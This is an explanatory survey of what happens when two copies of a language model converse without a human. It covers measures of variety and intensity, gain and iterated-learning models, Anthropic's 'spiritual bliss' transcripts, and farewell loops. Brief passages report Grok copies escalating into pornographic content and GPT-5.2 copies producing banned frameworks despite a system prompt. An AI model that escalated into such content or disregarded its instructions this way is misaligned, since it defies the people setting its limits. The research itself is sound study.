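# Whether exchanges between copies of one language model turn bland or turn extreme

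## What the question asks and how blandness and extremity are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat assistant is a language model trained to continue a conversation with helpful replies. Normally a person writes the other half of the conversation, but in a self-interaction, a second running session of the same model writes it. Researchers call each session an instance, or a copy. Without a human taking part, these conversations drift. Some studies find that they become flat and repetitive, while others find that they become more mystical, hostile or reckless.

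Conversations between copies of one model can end very differently. Two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to talk about climbing, ended by repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reproduces one conversation that ends with "Namaste" and bracketed notes of silence, and another that turns into rows of spiral emoji.

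### How a self-interaction is built

A short script passes messages between two instances of the model, A and B. It sends a seed prompt, the opening text, to A as a user's message. It then sends A's reply to B, also as a user's message, and B's reply back to A, continuing until it reaches its turn limit. Both instances run on the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), but each has its own copy of the growing transcript, in which its own messages are labeled as the assistant's and the other instance's as the user's.

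*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a system for generating artificial dialogues, stores the transcript under neutral speaker names and relabels it before every reply, so that each instance sees its own lines marked SELF and the other's marked PARTNER. With an ordinary running transcript, the assigned personalities drifted further, and one speaker sometimes came to mirror the other's language and stance, which is known as echoing. With relabelling, human checkers found no echoing. Some of the sameness in a carelessly built self-interaction may therefore come from how the transcript is labelled.

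The designs otherwise vary a lot. Anthropic gave its instances open invitations such as "You have complete freedom" and ran them for 30 turns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, staged debates of 20 turns. A system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) told one instance to support a proposal such as tuition-free college and the other to oppose it, and a neutral opening followed as the user's message. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, put three instances together with no topic and let some groups run for 1,000 rounds, so "late in the conversation" can refer to a much later point there than in the other two studies.

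None of these exchanges includes a person. Someone chatting with an assistant brings in things from outside, such as a deadline, a bad mood or a new question. People also get bored and leave. In a self-interaction, each output becomes the next input and nothing new enters. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models started from a single sentence and stayed coherent for several turns. In most runs, each model then began repeating the other's last message and continued until the 25-turn limit.

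These exchanges are also odd because an assistant's training prepares it for a user who needs something, and here the "user" is another assistant. Earlier in the climbing conversation, each instance kept offering to tailor a training plan once the other had described its level and goals, but neither had any to describe.

### Four terms: base model, post-training, temperature, context

A base model is a language model that has completed only the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. It has no fixed character and will continue whatever text it is given, whether that is a forum quarrel or a sermon.

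Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a default manner. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic lists human feedback, training based on written principles, and training in selected character traits. The default manner holds better in some conversations than in others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over long conversations with a simulated user. The models stayed near their assistant pattern when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. This drift matters for self-interaction because copies with no task often turn to philosophical discussion of AI.

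Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. The model assigns every candidate word a probability, and the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, those values stay the same at T = 1. The more likely word rises to 0.94 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at T = 2, and at T = 0 the sampler always picks it. Kong and colleagues used 0.9 as their standard setting and tried values up to 2.0, where the text often broke into fragments.

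Context is everything the model can read when it writes its next message: the system prompt, the transcript, and anything else the script puts there. The weights do not change during a conversation, so nothing else carries over between messages, and any drift within a self-interaction has to happen through the context. In very long runs the transcript no longer fits, and researchers have to choose what to keep. Kong and colleagues kept the most recent exchanges and added older passages from the same conversation that a search program had selected as relevant.

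### Bland and extreme are not opposites

The spiral conversations are both repetitive and strange, so they don't fit on a single scale from dull repetition to frenzy. One of Anthropic's transcripts contained 2,725 spiral emoji, which must make it one of the most repetitive conversations on record as well as one of the strangest in theme.

Conversations between copies of a model can change in variety and in intensity. Variety is how much the messages differ from one another, and a conversation with little variety is narrow. Intensity is how forceful or emotional each message is. Either can change without the other, so there are four possible outcomes: narrow and mild, narrow and intense, varied and mild, or varied and intense.

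Ko and Geiping's debates give rough examples of how to measure variety and intensity. They used ROUGE-L as a sign of variety. It scores from 0 to 1 how much of one message's wording recurs, in the same order, in the next. As one sign of intensity, they had another language model rate assertiveness from 0 to 1, meaning how hard the speaker presses the other to accept a position. The table gives the overlap each model's conversations reached and its average assertiveness in turns 18 to 20.

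| | Calm | Intense |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Claude Haiku: overlap about 0.2, assertiveness 0.29 | Grok 4.1: overlap about 0.2, assertiveness 0.54 |
| Narrow | GPT-4o mini: overlap 0.67 to 0.85, assertiveness 0.24 | Nemotron: overlap 0.67 to 0.85, assertiveness 0.75 |

Nemotron, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, ended in manifesto-like slogans repeated word for word. GPT-4o mini ended in rounds of thanks and praise. Both were repeating themselves, so a repetition score alone does not distinguish them. Claude Haiku kept commenting on the conversation itself, while Grok mostly went on arguing. The cells are relative because nobody has set a score at which a conversation counts as intense. A different measure can also move a model to another cell.

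### Measuring variety

The most common measures start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let message A be (1, 0), message B (0.8, 0.6) and message C (0, 1). Each list can be drawn as an arrow of length one, so we can find the cosine of the angle between two arrows by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The cosine is 0.8 for A and B, and 0 for A and C. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so B is 0.2 from A, and C is 1.0 from A.

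Real distances fall within a narrower range. When Kong and colleagues sorted their models' utterances by topic, using word counts alone, two utterances on the same topic were 0.41 apart on average, and two on different topics were 0.68 apart. To check that distance tracks meaning, they had two language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of excerpts without seeing the distances. The ratings fell as distance rose (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72). This is decent support, though both the ratings and the distances came from machines.

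A study's findings depend heavily on which distance it reports. Distance from the opening shows how far a conversation has travelled but not whether it is still moving, so a conversation that jumps to a new subject and then repeats a single sentence forever keeps a high score. Distance between neighbouring stretches detects that repetition. Distance between separate runs shows whether the model ends up in the same place each time. Message length also affects the measurements. Kong and colleagues found that messages in Reddit threads strayed further from the opening message than their models' messages did, and adjusting for message length removed between a quarter and a third of that gap.

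The Vendi score describes a whole set of messages at once. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022) as an effective number: a score of m means that the set is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. The calculation puts the similarity of every pair into a square table, divides the table by the number of items, and takes its eigenvalues λ, a set of numbers that add up to one and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is then

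Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

For two messages with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical messages (s = 1) give eigenvalues of 1 and 0, and a score of 1. Unrelated messages (s = 0) give 1/2 and 1/2, and a score of 2. Messages A and B from above (s = 0.8) give 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of about 1.4, so the pair counts as about 1.4 distinct messages. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the general range, from 1 when all items are identical to the number of items when all are fully dissimilar.

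Kong and colleagues divide the score by the number of items so that the maximum is always 1. On matched topics, sets of twenty short passages from Reddit threads averaged 0.56, equivalent to about eleven distinct passages. The models averaged 0.25, or about five. Scores from different designs are not directly comparable. In a separate analysis by the same researchers, which used ten snippets of 16 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), topic-free conversations scored about 0.7. The score also ignores order, so a conversation that alternates A, B, A, B can score the same as one that moves once from A to B and stays there.

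Compression can measure repetition without an embedding model. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by storing repeated strings only once, so repetitive text shrinks more. Suppose a varied transcript of 1,000 bytes compresses to 500 bytes, a compression ratio of 2. A transcript of the same length that repeats one 50-byte sentence twenty times might compress to 80 bytes, a ratio of 12.5. Studies define the ratio differently, so readers need to check the definition before comparing results. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) divides the original size by the compressed size, as here, so a higher number means more repetition, while *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original, so a higher number means less.

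Gzip also doesn't measure meaning, so two instances that thank each other in fresh words every turn will score as varied. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), machine-written text compressed to 0.587 of its original size and human text to 0.541, which makes the machine text more varied by this measure. Yet the same machine text was easier for GPT-2, an older language model, to predict, which suggests it was less varied. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) also cautions that text length distorts diversity measures in general, which is a problem when messages shrink from paragraphs to single words.

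Counting vocabulary can also mislead. Kong and colleagues report that vocabulary grows while meaning narrows, whereas Ko and Geiping report nearly the reverse, with wording that narrows while similarity in meaning stays flat or falls. These findings conflict partly because the two papers measure vocabulary differently. Kong and colleagues keep a running total of distinct words, which can't go down. Ko and Geiping measure how evenly each turn spreads its usage over different words, which can go down and tends to when messages get shorter. Kong and colleagues also compared their total with chance. After 500 rounds the conversations had used 3,572 distinct words on average, and drawing words at random with the same overall frequencies would have produced 3,382, so most of the growth comes from the text getting longer.

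### Measuring intensity

No measure of intensity is as mechanical as gzip, so researchers usually have another language model, the judge, score each message on a written scale. Ko and Geiping had their judge sort messages into four levels of emotional strength, from flat or technical language to highly intense feeling, which they converted to 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. If the first three messages of a conversation score 0, 0.33 and 0.33, and the last three score 0.66, 1 and 1, average intensity has risen by 0.67, from 0.22 to 0.89. A separate score, from −1 to 1, measures whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Bliss and rage can therefore score as equally intense, as a neutral measure should allow.

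Emotional strength is also separate from force, the judge's rating of how firmly a speaker commits to a claim. Nemotron's late messages scored 0.86 for force, but their sentiment was mostly neutral (0.72). Whether these messages count as extreme depends on whether a study defines intensity as force or as emotional strength.

The scale also stops at 1, so once messages reach that score, a conversation that keeps escalating looks the same as one that has levelled off at high intensity. A judge that reads one message at a time could easily rate a lone "[Silence]" as calm, although it closes one of the most rapturous exchanges in Anthropic's collection. The most serious gap is that the score can miss recklessness. Two agents can calmly agree on a dangerous plan, and a judge of emotional strength would score every message near zero. The agents' decisions are a better measure of that kind of extremity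 than their tone.

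## Why repeated exchange can settle, cycle or run away

If a judge scores each message in a conversation for warmth, the scores form a sequence. A simple rule that calculates each score from the one before can make the sequence level off, swing back and forth, or climb without limit. Such rules leave out nearly everything about language, but they help in interpreting the experiments. They also show that a conversation that settles down can do so at an extreme level of warmth.

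### Gain and the resting point

Let x be the warmth of one message. Suppose each reply carries over a fixed share of that warmth and adds a fixed amount of its own:

next x = c + g·x + noise

The factor g is the gain. The constant c is the warmth a reply would have even if the previous message had none. The noise is random variation from sampling, which averages out to zero. Copies of one model under the same instructions have the same c and g, so one rule covers both speakers. In a conversation between two different models, the gain over a full round is the product of their individual gains. A model with a gain of 1.2 would escalate with its own copy, but with a partner whose gain is 0.7, the product is 0.84 and the pair settles.

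The resting point is the level that reproduces itself. Without the noise, setting next x equal to x gives x = c + g·x, so x(1 − g) = c, and

x = c/(1 − g).

Each reply multiplies the distance from the resting point by g. If g is between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks toward zero wherever the conversation starts. If g is above 1, the distance grows. The table starts from x = 1 with c = 0.5.

| Gain | 1 reply | 10 replies | 20 replies | 50 replies | Outcome |
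|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | settles at 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.3 | settles at 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.60 | 10.6 | 35 | 699 | keeps growing |

The conversation with a gain of 0.95 also settles, but it takes longer than the one with 0.8 and ends four times as warm. It is still climbing after 20 replies, so someone who stopped reading there could easily mistake it for a runaway. Each step is g times the one before, so the steps shrink at a gain of 0.95 (0.45, 0.43, 0.41) and grow at 1.1 (0.60, 0.66, 0.73). That difference is hard to see with noisy scores and only 20 or 30 turns.

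A real conversation can't reach 699, because the judge's scale has a maximum and there are only so many ways to be warmer. Once the warmth stops increasing, the messages may start to repeat, so a runaway exchange can end up both intense and limited in variety.

Researchers can estimate gain by fitting a line to data. Subtracting x from both sides of the rule gives a change of c + (g − 1)·x, so a plot of the change against the starting level has a slope of g − 1. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a similar method to language models' reasoning, fitting a line that predicts the change in a model's stated belief from its initial belief. A positive slope is a sign of entrenchment and corresponds to a gain above 1.

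In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar line to transmission chains, in which each instance sees only the previous instance's text and rewrites or continues it. They compared toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length in the original text and after 50 steps. For every combination of model, task and trait, the fitted line had a resting point that the process approached. But their slope covers all 50 steps, so a gain of 0.95 per step would appear as 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 0.08. That would look like a strong pull toward the resting point even though the pull at each step is weak.

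The gain model is testable. If it is right, equally warm messages should get equally warm replies on average, whether they come at turn 5 or turn 25. If the gain is below 1, conversations under the same instructions should settle around the same level of warmth, however they opened.

### Alexander's account of the bliss conversations

Scott Alexander gives an informal version of this model in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the rapturous exchanges in Anthropic's system card. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points and then stays in.

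Alexander's first example is a user who asks ChatGPT to reproduce an image exactly, then to reproduce the result, and so on. Each copy differs slightly from the last. After many rounds, the people in the picture have become monstrous caricatures of Black people, whoever they were at the start. Alexander suspects a very slight bias toward adding diversity, which nobody would notice in one image but which recurs in every round.

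On this account, Claude has a similar slight bias toward spiritual talk. Anthropic presumably trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the character that best fits those traits is "kind of a hippie", who also has a hippie's other interests. Claude still answers a question about flatworm genetics normally. But when two instances with nothing else to discuss build on each other's output over hundreds of interactions, the bias comes to dominate the conversation. Alexander calls this just a theory.

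A slight bias is a small c in the formula, and a small c isn't enough by itself to produce an unmistakable drift. If c is 0.01 on a scale where 1 is unmistakable, a conversation that starts at 0 with a gain of 0.5 settles at 0.02, which is too little to notice. With a gain of 0.99 it settles at 1, but it needs about 300 replies to get within 5% of that. Anthropic's conversations ran for only 30 turns. In 30 replies, a gain of exactly 1 brings the conversation only to 0.3, and reaching 1 requires a gain of about 1.07.

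So either the bias is not that slight, or the replies amplify the spiritual tone they receive. Amplification is plausible for assistants that tend to agree with and flatter whoever they talk to, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. An experimenter could stop a conversation halfway through the rise in spiritual tone and sample the next reply many times. If those replies were on average less spiritual than the message they answered, compounding could not explain the rise. A sudden jump from ordinary talk to intense spiritual language in a single message would also count against compounding.

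### Chains of learners that return to their prior

The gain model doesn't explain where c and g come from. A theory of language evolution ties the end point to what the speakers expected before they heard anything. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed iterated learning in a chain of learners. Each learner hears some sentences from the previous one, guesses which language produced them, and uses that guess to produce sentences for the next.

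The learners are Bayesian, meaning that they combine two probabilities. The prior, P(h), is how probable a learner considers a hypothesis h before hearing anything. The likelihood, P(d|h), is how probable the data d would be if h were true. The learner's belief after hearing the data, the posterior, is proportional to their product:

P(h|d) ∝ P(d|h) · P(h)

Suppose each learner then samples from the posterior, so that it picks a hypothesis with a 70% posterior 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds h converges to its prior probability, P(h), whatever the first learner heard. This requires that learners can get from any hypothesis to any other and don't alternate in a fixed rhythm. The opening data enter the chain only once, but the prior acts at every step.

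Their example with two languages works just as well for two styles of conversation, warm and plain. Every learner has a prior of 0.6 for warm. Half of all messages sound the same in both styles. The other half carry a marker of the speaker's style, which is wrong 5% of the time. A neutral message leaves the learner's belief in warm at 0.6, a warm marker raises it to 0.97, and a plain marker lowers it to 0.07. After a plain speaker, the chance that the next one is warm is therefore

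0.5 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.07 + 0.025 × 0.97 ≈ 0.36.

After a warm speaker, the same sum gives 0.76. These numbers define a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In a chain that starts plain, the probability of a warm speaker is 0.36 on the next turn, then 0.50, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.59. In one that starts warm, it is 0.76, then 0.66, 0.63, 0.61 and 0.60. Across many chains, the shares stop changing when as many chains switch from warm to plain as from plain to warm. A plain speaker is followed by a warm one with probability 0.36, and a warm speaker by a plain one with probability 0.24, so the warm share settles at 0.36/(0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6, which is the prior.

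In this result, the exchange gradually removes the opening's influence but leaves the learners' preference at its original strength. The preference is amplified when learners always choose the more probable hypothesis instead of sampling. They then treat every neutral message as warm, so a plain speaker's successor turns warm with probability 0.525, and a warm speaker's successor turns plain with probability 0.025. The warm share ends at 0.525/0.55, or about 95%. It would end there for any prior from just over 50% to just under 95%, so a strong outcome is a poor guide to how strong the original preference was.

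Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found a much larger effect with learners of this kind. Their miniature languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes. Of the 256 possible languages, only four are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class. Together these four had 2.3% of the prior probability, but their share rose to 58% when each learner heard ten examples and to 84% when each heard three. With fewer examples, each learner has to fill in more from its own expectations.

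Sampling a hypothesis is like generating text at temperature 1, and choosing the best hypothesis is like generating it at temperature 0. The comparison holds only roughly, because temperature acts on single words, while a style is spread over a whole message.

### Using chains to read out a model's prior

If a chain ends at the prior, researchers can run one to find out what the prior is. Kalish (2007) had people learn mathematical functions from one another and confirmed that such chains come to reflect people's own biases. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to estimate GPT-4's priors. For lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. Then they drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1. The lifespan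 chains converged in about two steps, while chains about film earnings took eleven.

In another version, researchers gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and had it predict the number of heads in another 100. They then used its prediction to generate the next ten flips. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails. If the results reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior treats most coins as almost completely biased, which is strange, although chains of human participants give a similar result.

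Cui and Yu (2025) give a simpler explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. A model might just repeat the proportion it saw, giving 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing 7 in 10. If the next ten flips happen to contain 6 or 8 heads, the model repeats that proportion instead, and the chain wanders until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays. This is the gain model with g = 1 and c = 0, in which noise alone carries the chain to an extreme.

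They varied the starting value to test whether the chains revealed a prior, because a chain that does should end the same way from any start. GPT-4o mini's coin chains ended differently depending on the start. The coin chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended the same way from any start, and they did not cluster at the extremes. On lifespans, every model passed the test.

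If conversations between copies keep ending in extreme states, the model's prior may favor those states, or they may result only from chance and the copies imitating each other. If the end state depends on how the conversation opened, it does not show the model's prior.

### Cycles and separate basins

The two-state chain doesn't always converge. If both switching probabilities are 0, the exchange keeps the style it opened with, warm or plain. If both are 1, it alternates between the two styles forever.

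The gain model can behave in the same two ways once the scale has limits. Let x run from −1 (hostile) to 1 (warm), with c = 0 and a gain of 1.5. A start at 0.1 goes to 0.15, 0.23, 0.34, 0.51, 0.76 and then 1, where it stays. A start at −0.1 goes to −1 in the same way. Both 1 and −1 are attractors, and each has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. The basins meet at 0. The same model under the same rule therefore ends up gushing or abusive depending on whether the opening was slightly friendly or slightly hostile.

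If the gain is −1.5, each speaker answers with the opposite tone, and more strongly. A tone that starts at 0.1 goes to −0.15, 0.23, −0.34, and ends up swinging between 1 and −1. This is a limit cycle, an attractor made of several states that repeat in order. With text, the cycle can be as simple as two messages that each prompt the other. The two instances that kept trading the same two lines about climbing grades seem to have entered such a cycle.

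In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) sorts loops by how their embeddings change. A contractive loop settles in one cluster of similar meanings, an oscillatory loop keeps returning to several clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles. With the same model, repeated paraphrasing was contractive and repeated negation was exploratory. Tacheny saw no oscillation, though other researchers have measured two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing.

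Separate basins are harder to establish. In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran with two Llama 3 models, positivity split into a high and a low group. There may be two basins, which a single fitted line can't represent, or the cheerful and gloomy source texts may each have kept something of their subject. A direct test is to change a settled conversation and see where it goes. It should return after a small change if it is in an attractor, and a large enough change should make it settle elsewhere if there is a second basin.

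### The whole transcript is the state

These models fit transmission chains best, because each instance in a chain sees only the last text. In a conversation, both instances reread the whole transcript before every reply. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model is still a Markov chain if the state is everything in its context window. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are about T to the power K states. For 50,000 tokens and a window of ten tokens, that is about 10 to the 47th power. The theory of Markov chains still applies, but a conversation of 30 turns, or even 1,000, visits so few of these states that the chain's long-run distribution may never matter.

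Rereading also changes the gain. Suppose a reply carries over 0.6 of the warmth of the last message and 0.5 of the warmth of the message before it. The two shares add up to 1.1, so warmth grows, and a conversation that starts with two messages at 1 continues with 1.1, 1.16 and 1.25. Someone who tested only single replies to single messages would measure 0.6 and wrongly expect the conversation to settle.

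Rereading can also slow drift. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes an experiment in which people copied drawings from one another. The drawings grew simpler along the chain when people drew from memory, but remained as complex as the original when the drawing stayed in view. An instance that can still read the opening is more like the people with the drawing in view. In a very long run, though, the opening may drop out of the context window. The influence of a seed message can fade, but a system prompt stays, so it acts as part of c and shifts the resting point.

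Bayesian theory makes a different prediction for a learner that rereads the whole series as it adds its own samples. The learner gets no new information from those samples, so its average prediction over many runs should stay where it began, though individual runs may settle at different levels.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* In one experiment, a model read 50 coin flips and then continued the series. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, drift was more common. This is evidence against the strict Bayesian account, but the models are old, and the order of messages matters in a way that the order of coin flips doesn't. The general tendency may hold even if the theorem doesn't apply, since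 *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites earlier work in which non-Bayesian learners produced broadly similar dynamics.

Other parts of the mathematics don't carry over to text. The classical theorems that guarantee stability require a smooth rule with known bounds, and Tacheny notes that nobody can verify this for a prompt and a language model. Researchers can only report that a loop remained stable for as long as they ran it.

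Traits also affect one another. Suppose warmth and agreement each have a gain of 0.8, so either would settle alone. Suppose also that 0.3 times the last message's agreement is added to the reply's warmth, and 0.3 times the last message's warmth is added to the reply's agreement. If both traits start at 1, they reach 1.1 after one reply and 1.21 after two, and they keep growing by 10% per reply. An experimenter who measured each trait with the other held at zero would find a gain of 0.8 both times and miss the runaway growth.

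## What happens when two copies are left to talk freely

In the simplest kind of self-interaction, the instances have no task or roles, and the seed prompt lets them discuss anything. Anthropic has published the largest collections of such conversations, and smaller tests cover models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies. Most of these conversations lose variety. Whether they also become intense depends on the model, and this changed among Anthropic's models within about a year.

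### Claude Opus 4 and the spiritual bliss pattern

For its May 2025 system card, Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4. The conversations tend to follow the same pattern. The instances greet each other as AIs and ask about each other's experience. In 90 to 100% of conversations, they quickly move on to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thank each other at length, and their language becomes poetic and spiritual. By turn 30, most conversations have turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit phrases, emoji or messages made of blank space. The instances rarely mention gods or spirits, and the themes are closer to an irreligious Buddhism. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

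The word "consciousness" appears in all 200 transcripts, 96 times on average, or about three times per turn. That alone doesn't show that the conversations become spiritual, since two instances could discuss consciousness drily. "Eternal" (54 uses on average, and missing from only one transcript) and "dance" (60 uses on average) are better evidence, because "dance" is unlikely to come up that often in a sober discussion of the philosophy of mind. But a few extreme conversations pull these averages up, including one with 531 uses of "dance".

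Emoji are less evenly spread across the transcripts than the words are. The most common one, a swirling star, appears in 65.5% of transcripts, the folded hands in 42.5% and the Om symbol in 32%. The spiral appears in only 16.5%, or 33 transcripts, but averages 15 uses over all 200 conversations, or about 3,000 in total. One transcript contains 2,725 of these and the other 32 share fewer than 300, so the famous spiral conversation is not typical of what Opus 4 did.

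People who retell these results often confuse what the conversations were about with how they ended. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, an online post, says that about 100% of open-ended conversations progress into bliss, and refers readers to the system card. But the card's figure of 90 to 100% is for conversations that discuss consciousness, and it says only that "most" reach the spiritual ending. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation themselves, they still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual part.

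Anthropic also showed the transcripts to Claude Opus 4 and asked for its interpretation. Its response expressed wonder and concluded that such conversations should continue. This is weak evidence about what the conversations mean, since a third instance has the same tendencies as the two in the transcripts.

### The same test on later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. This time it compared a series of its models, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. It started the conversations with variations on the prompt "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic reported the main topic and the ending separately, which makes the results easier to interpret.

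The main topic changed a lot from one generation to the next. It was consciousness in 72% of conversations between instances of Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model of 2025, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common topic was whether the exchange was a performance for Opus 4.6 (46%), uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%), and the conversation itself for the small model Haiku 4.5 (50%). Ko and Geiping also saw a Haiku model discuss the conversation itself in the debates they studied.

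Part of the drop from 72% may come from how Anthropic divided the topics. The uncertainty that Mythos Preview discusses is mostly about its own experiences. It typically opens by asking what the other instance's experience is like right now, and requests an unrehearsed answer. Opus 4, in the opening that Anthropic reproduces, asks nearly the same question about what kind of consciousness or experience the other has. Mythos Preview expresses more uncertainty about the answer, and that seems to be enough to put the conversation in a different category.

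The endings changed more clearly. Anthropic found the bliss ending in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of the conversations between models from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by sending single emoji back and forth in 66% and 57% of their conversations, respectively. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to finish.

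The two cards describe bliss differently, so the 32% figure does not show that Opus 4.1 was calmer than Opus 4. The later card describes it as long sequences of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while the earlier card also included gratitude, Sanskrit and silence. The quiet conversation that ended in "Namaste" might not count under the later description. Emoji counts suggest that Opus 4.1 was wilder than Opus 4. It averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, while the twelve most widespread emoji in the Opus 4 conversations add up to about 110. Mythos Preview averaged 37, and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2.

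Conversations between two copies lost their intensity from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, but they still narrowed. Two instances that exchange a thumbs-up for ten turns show about as little variety as two that exchange infinity symbols. The calmer models mostly ran out of new things to say too, which suggests that rapture wasn't what made the conversations repetitive. Anthropic notes that some pairs invent a small task or question to pursue together, but that this structure fades within a few turns.

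The models also prefer different emoji. Sonnet 4 and the early Opus models prefer stars and infinity symbols, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 prefer waves and thumbs-up signs, and Mythos Preview prefers handshakes, water and seedlings. Anthropic describes these differences as "personalities", but says it is unclear whether they are more than trained habits of style.

### Why the goodbyes don't stop

In one of the Mythos Preview conversations, the instances discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine or performed, write a sonnet about it, and then try to end the conversation. One sends a handshake emoji and promises there will be no more echoes. The other thanks it and agrees to let that be the last word. The next message is a turtle, which refers to a line in the sonnet, and the instances keep saying goodbye.

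Farewell loops like this are common across models. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a blog post about Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, describes instances that got stuck saying goodbye even though the seed was just "Hello there." The script is at least partly the cause. A person can leave after saying goodbye, but the script makes an instance reply to every message, and the polite reply to a goodbye is another goodbye. The Mythos Preview instances can describe the problem accurately, but each description is another message that the other instance has to answer.

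Sending an empty message is the closest an instance can come to leaving. Two instances of Opus 4.5 agreed that they had reached a natural end and sent each other blank messages for several turns. Then, with no outside prompting, one remarked that exchanging silence had become the same loop in its final form. The other agreed, and they said goodbye again. A conversation that looks finished can therefore resume, and a test with a fixed turn limit can easily miss this.

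Two copies can get stuck in a loop of farewells without repeating the same wording. OLMo 3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced a series of farewells about harbors, tides and guiding stars, rearranging the images in each message. A compression score would overstate the variety of such a loop because the wording changes more than the content does.

Anthropic ran another test that helps separate the model's own drift from its partner's effect. A user sends Mythos Preview the word "hi" over and over. For about seven turns the model comments on the pattern. Then it starts a diversion, such as a serialized story, and escalates it over 50 to 100 turns, often toward a climax at a round number. One story had eleven animals on a quest against a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrink to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

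The growth and the shrinking both resemble what happens between copies, but here the partner sends the same neutral word every time. In the gain model, such a partner has a gain of zero, so nothing should build up from one message to the next. The escalation has to come from the model rereading its own earlier replies. This shows that a model can escalate a conversation without a copy to reinforce it, but it doesn't prove that bliss conversations work the same way, since a story is different from a mood.

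### Models from other companies

Conversations between copies of other companies' models end in quite different ways when run for 30 turns from five open-ended seed prompts, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Each model's conversations end in roughly the same way across the five prompts.

Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 build frameworks when they talk to each other. One pair designed a "Growth Contract" for someone's career, revised it to version 3.1, and then asked each other for the job details needed to complete it, though neither had a job. One of them eventually chose engineering and proposed three projects. This habit is hard to suppress. Another pair had a system prompt that banned frameworks, version numbers and decision trees. They started with a relaxed conversation about days that are busy but unsatisfying, but by turn 22 they had produced a branching decision procedure.

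Conversations between copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast turn extreme instead. They mix physics, religion and slang until they are close to word salad. The copies coin words such as "HYPERBIGBANG" and call each other twins. Some conversations also escalate into pornographic content, most clearly two of the five. This escalation seems mostly specific to Grok.

OpenAI's older GPT-4o was duller. In about 30 conversations from open prompts, it mostly ended by repeating bullet points about some technology, and none of the conversations turned mystical. Yet GPT-4o can write in a mystical style at great length. When a correspondent with an established mystical persona wrote to it about stillness and sanctuary, it replied in the same style, including alchemical symbols. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the model has at least two basins and that an open prompt reliably starts it in the duller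 one.

Compressing the saved conversation files with Brotli, a program similar to gzip, gives a rough ranking of how repetitive they are. A higher ratio here means more repetition. Where there are two numbers, they come from two sets of runs.
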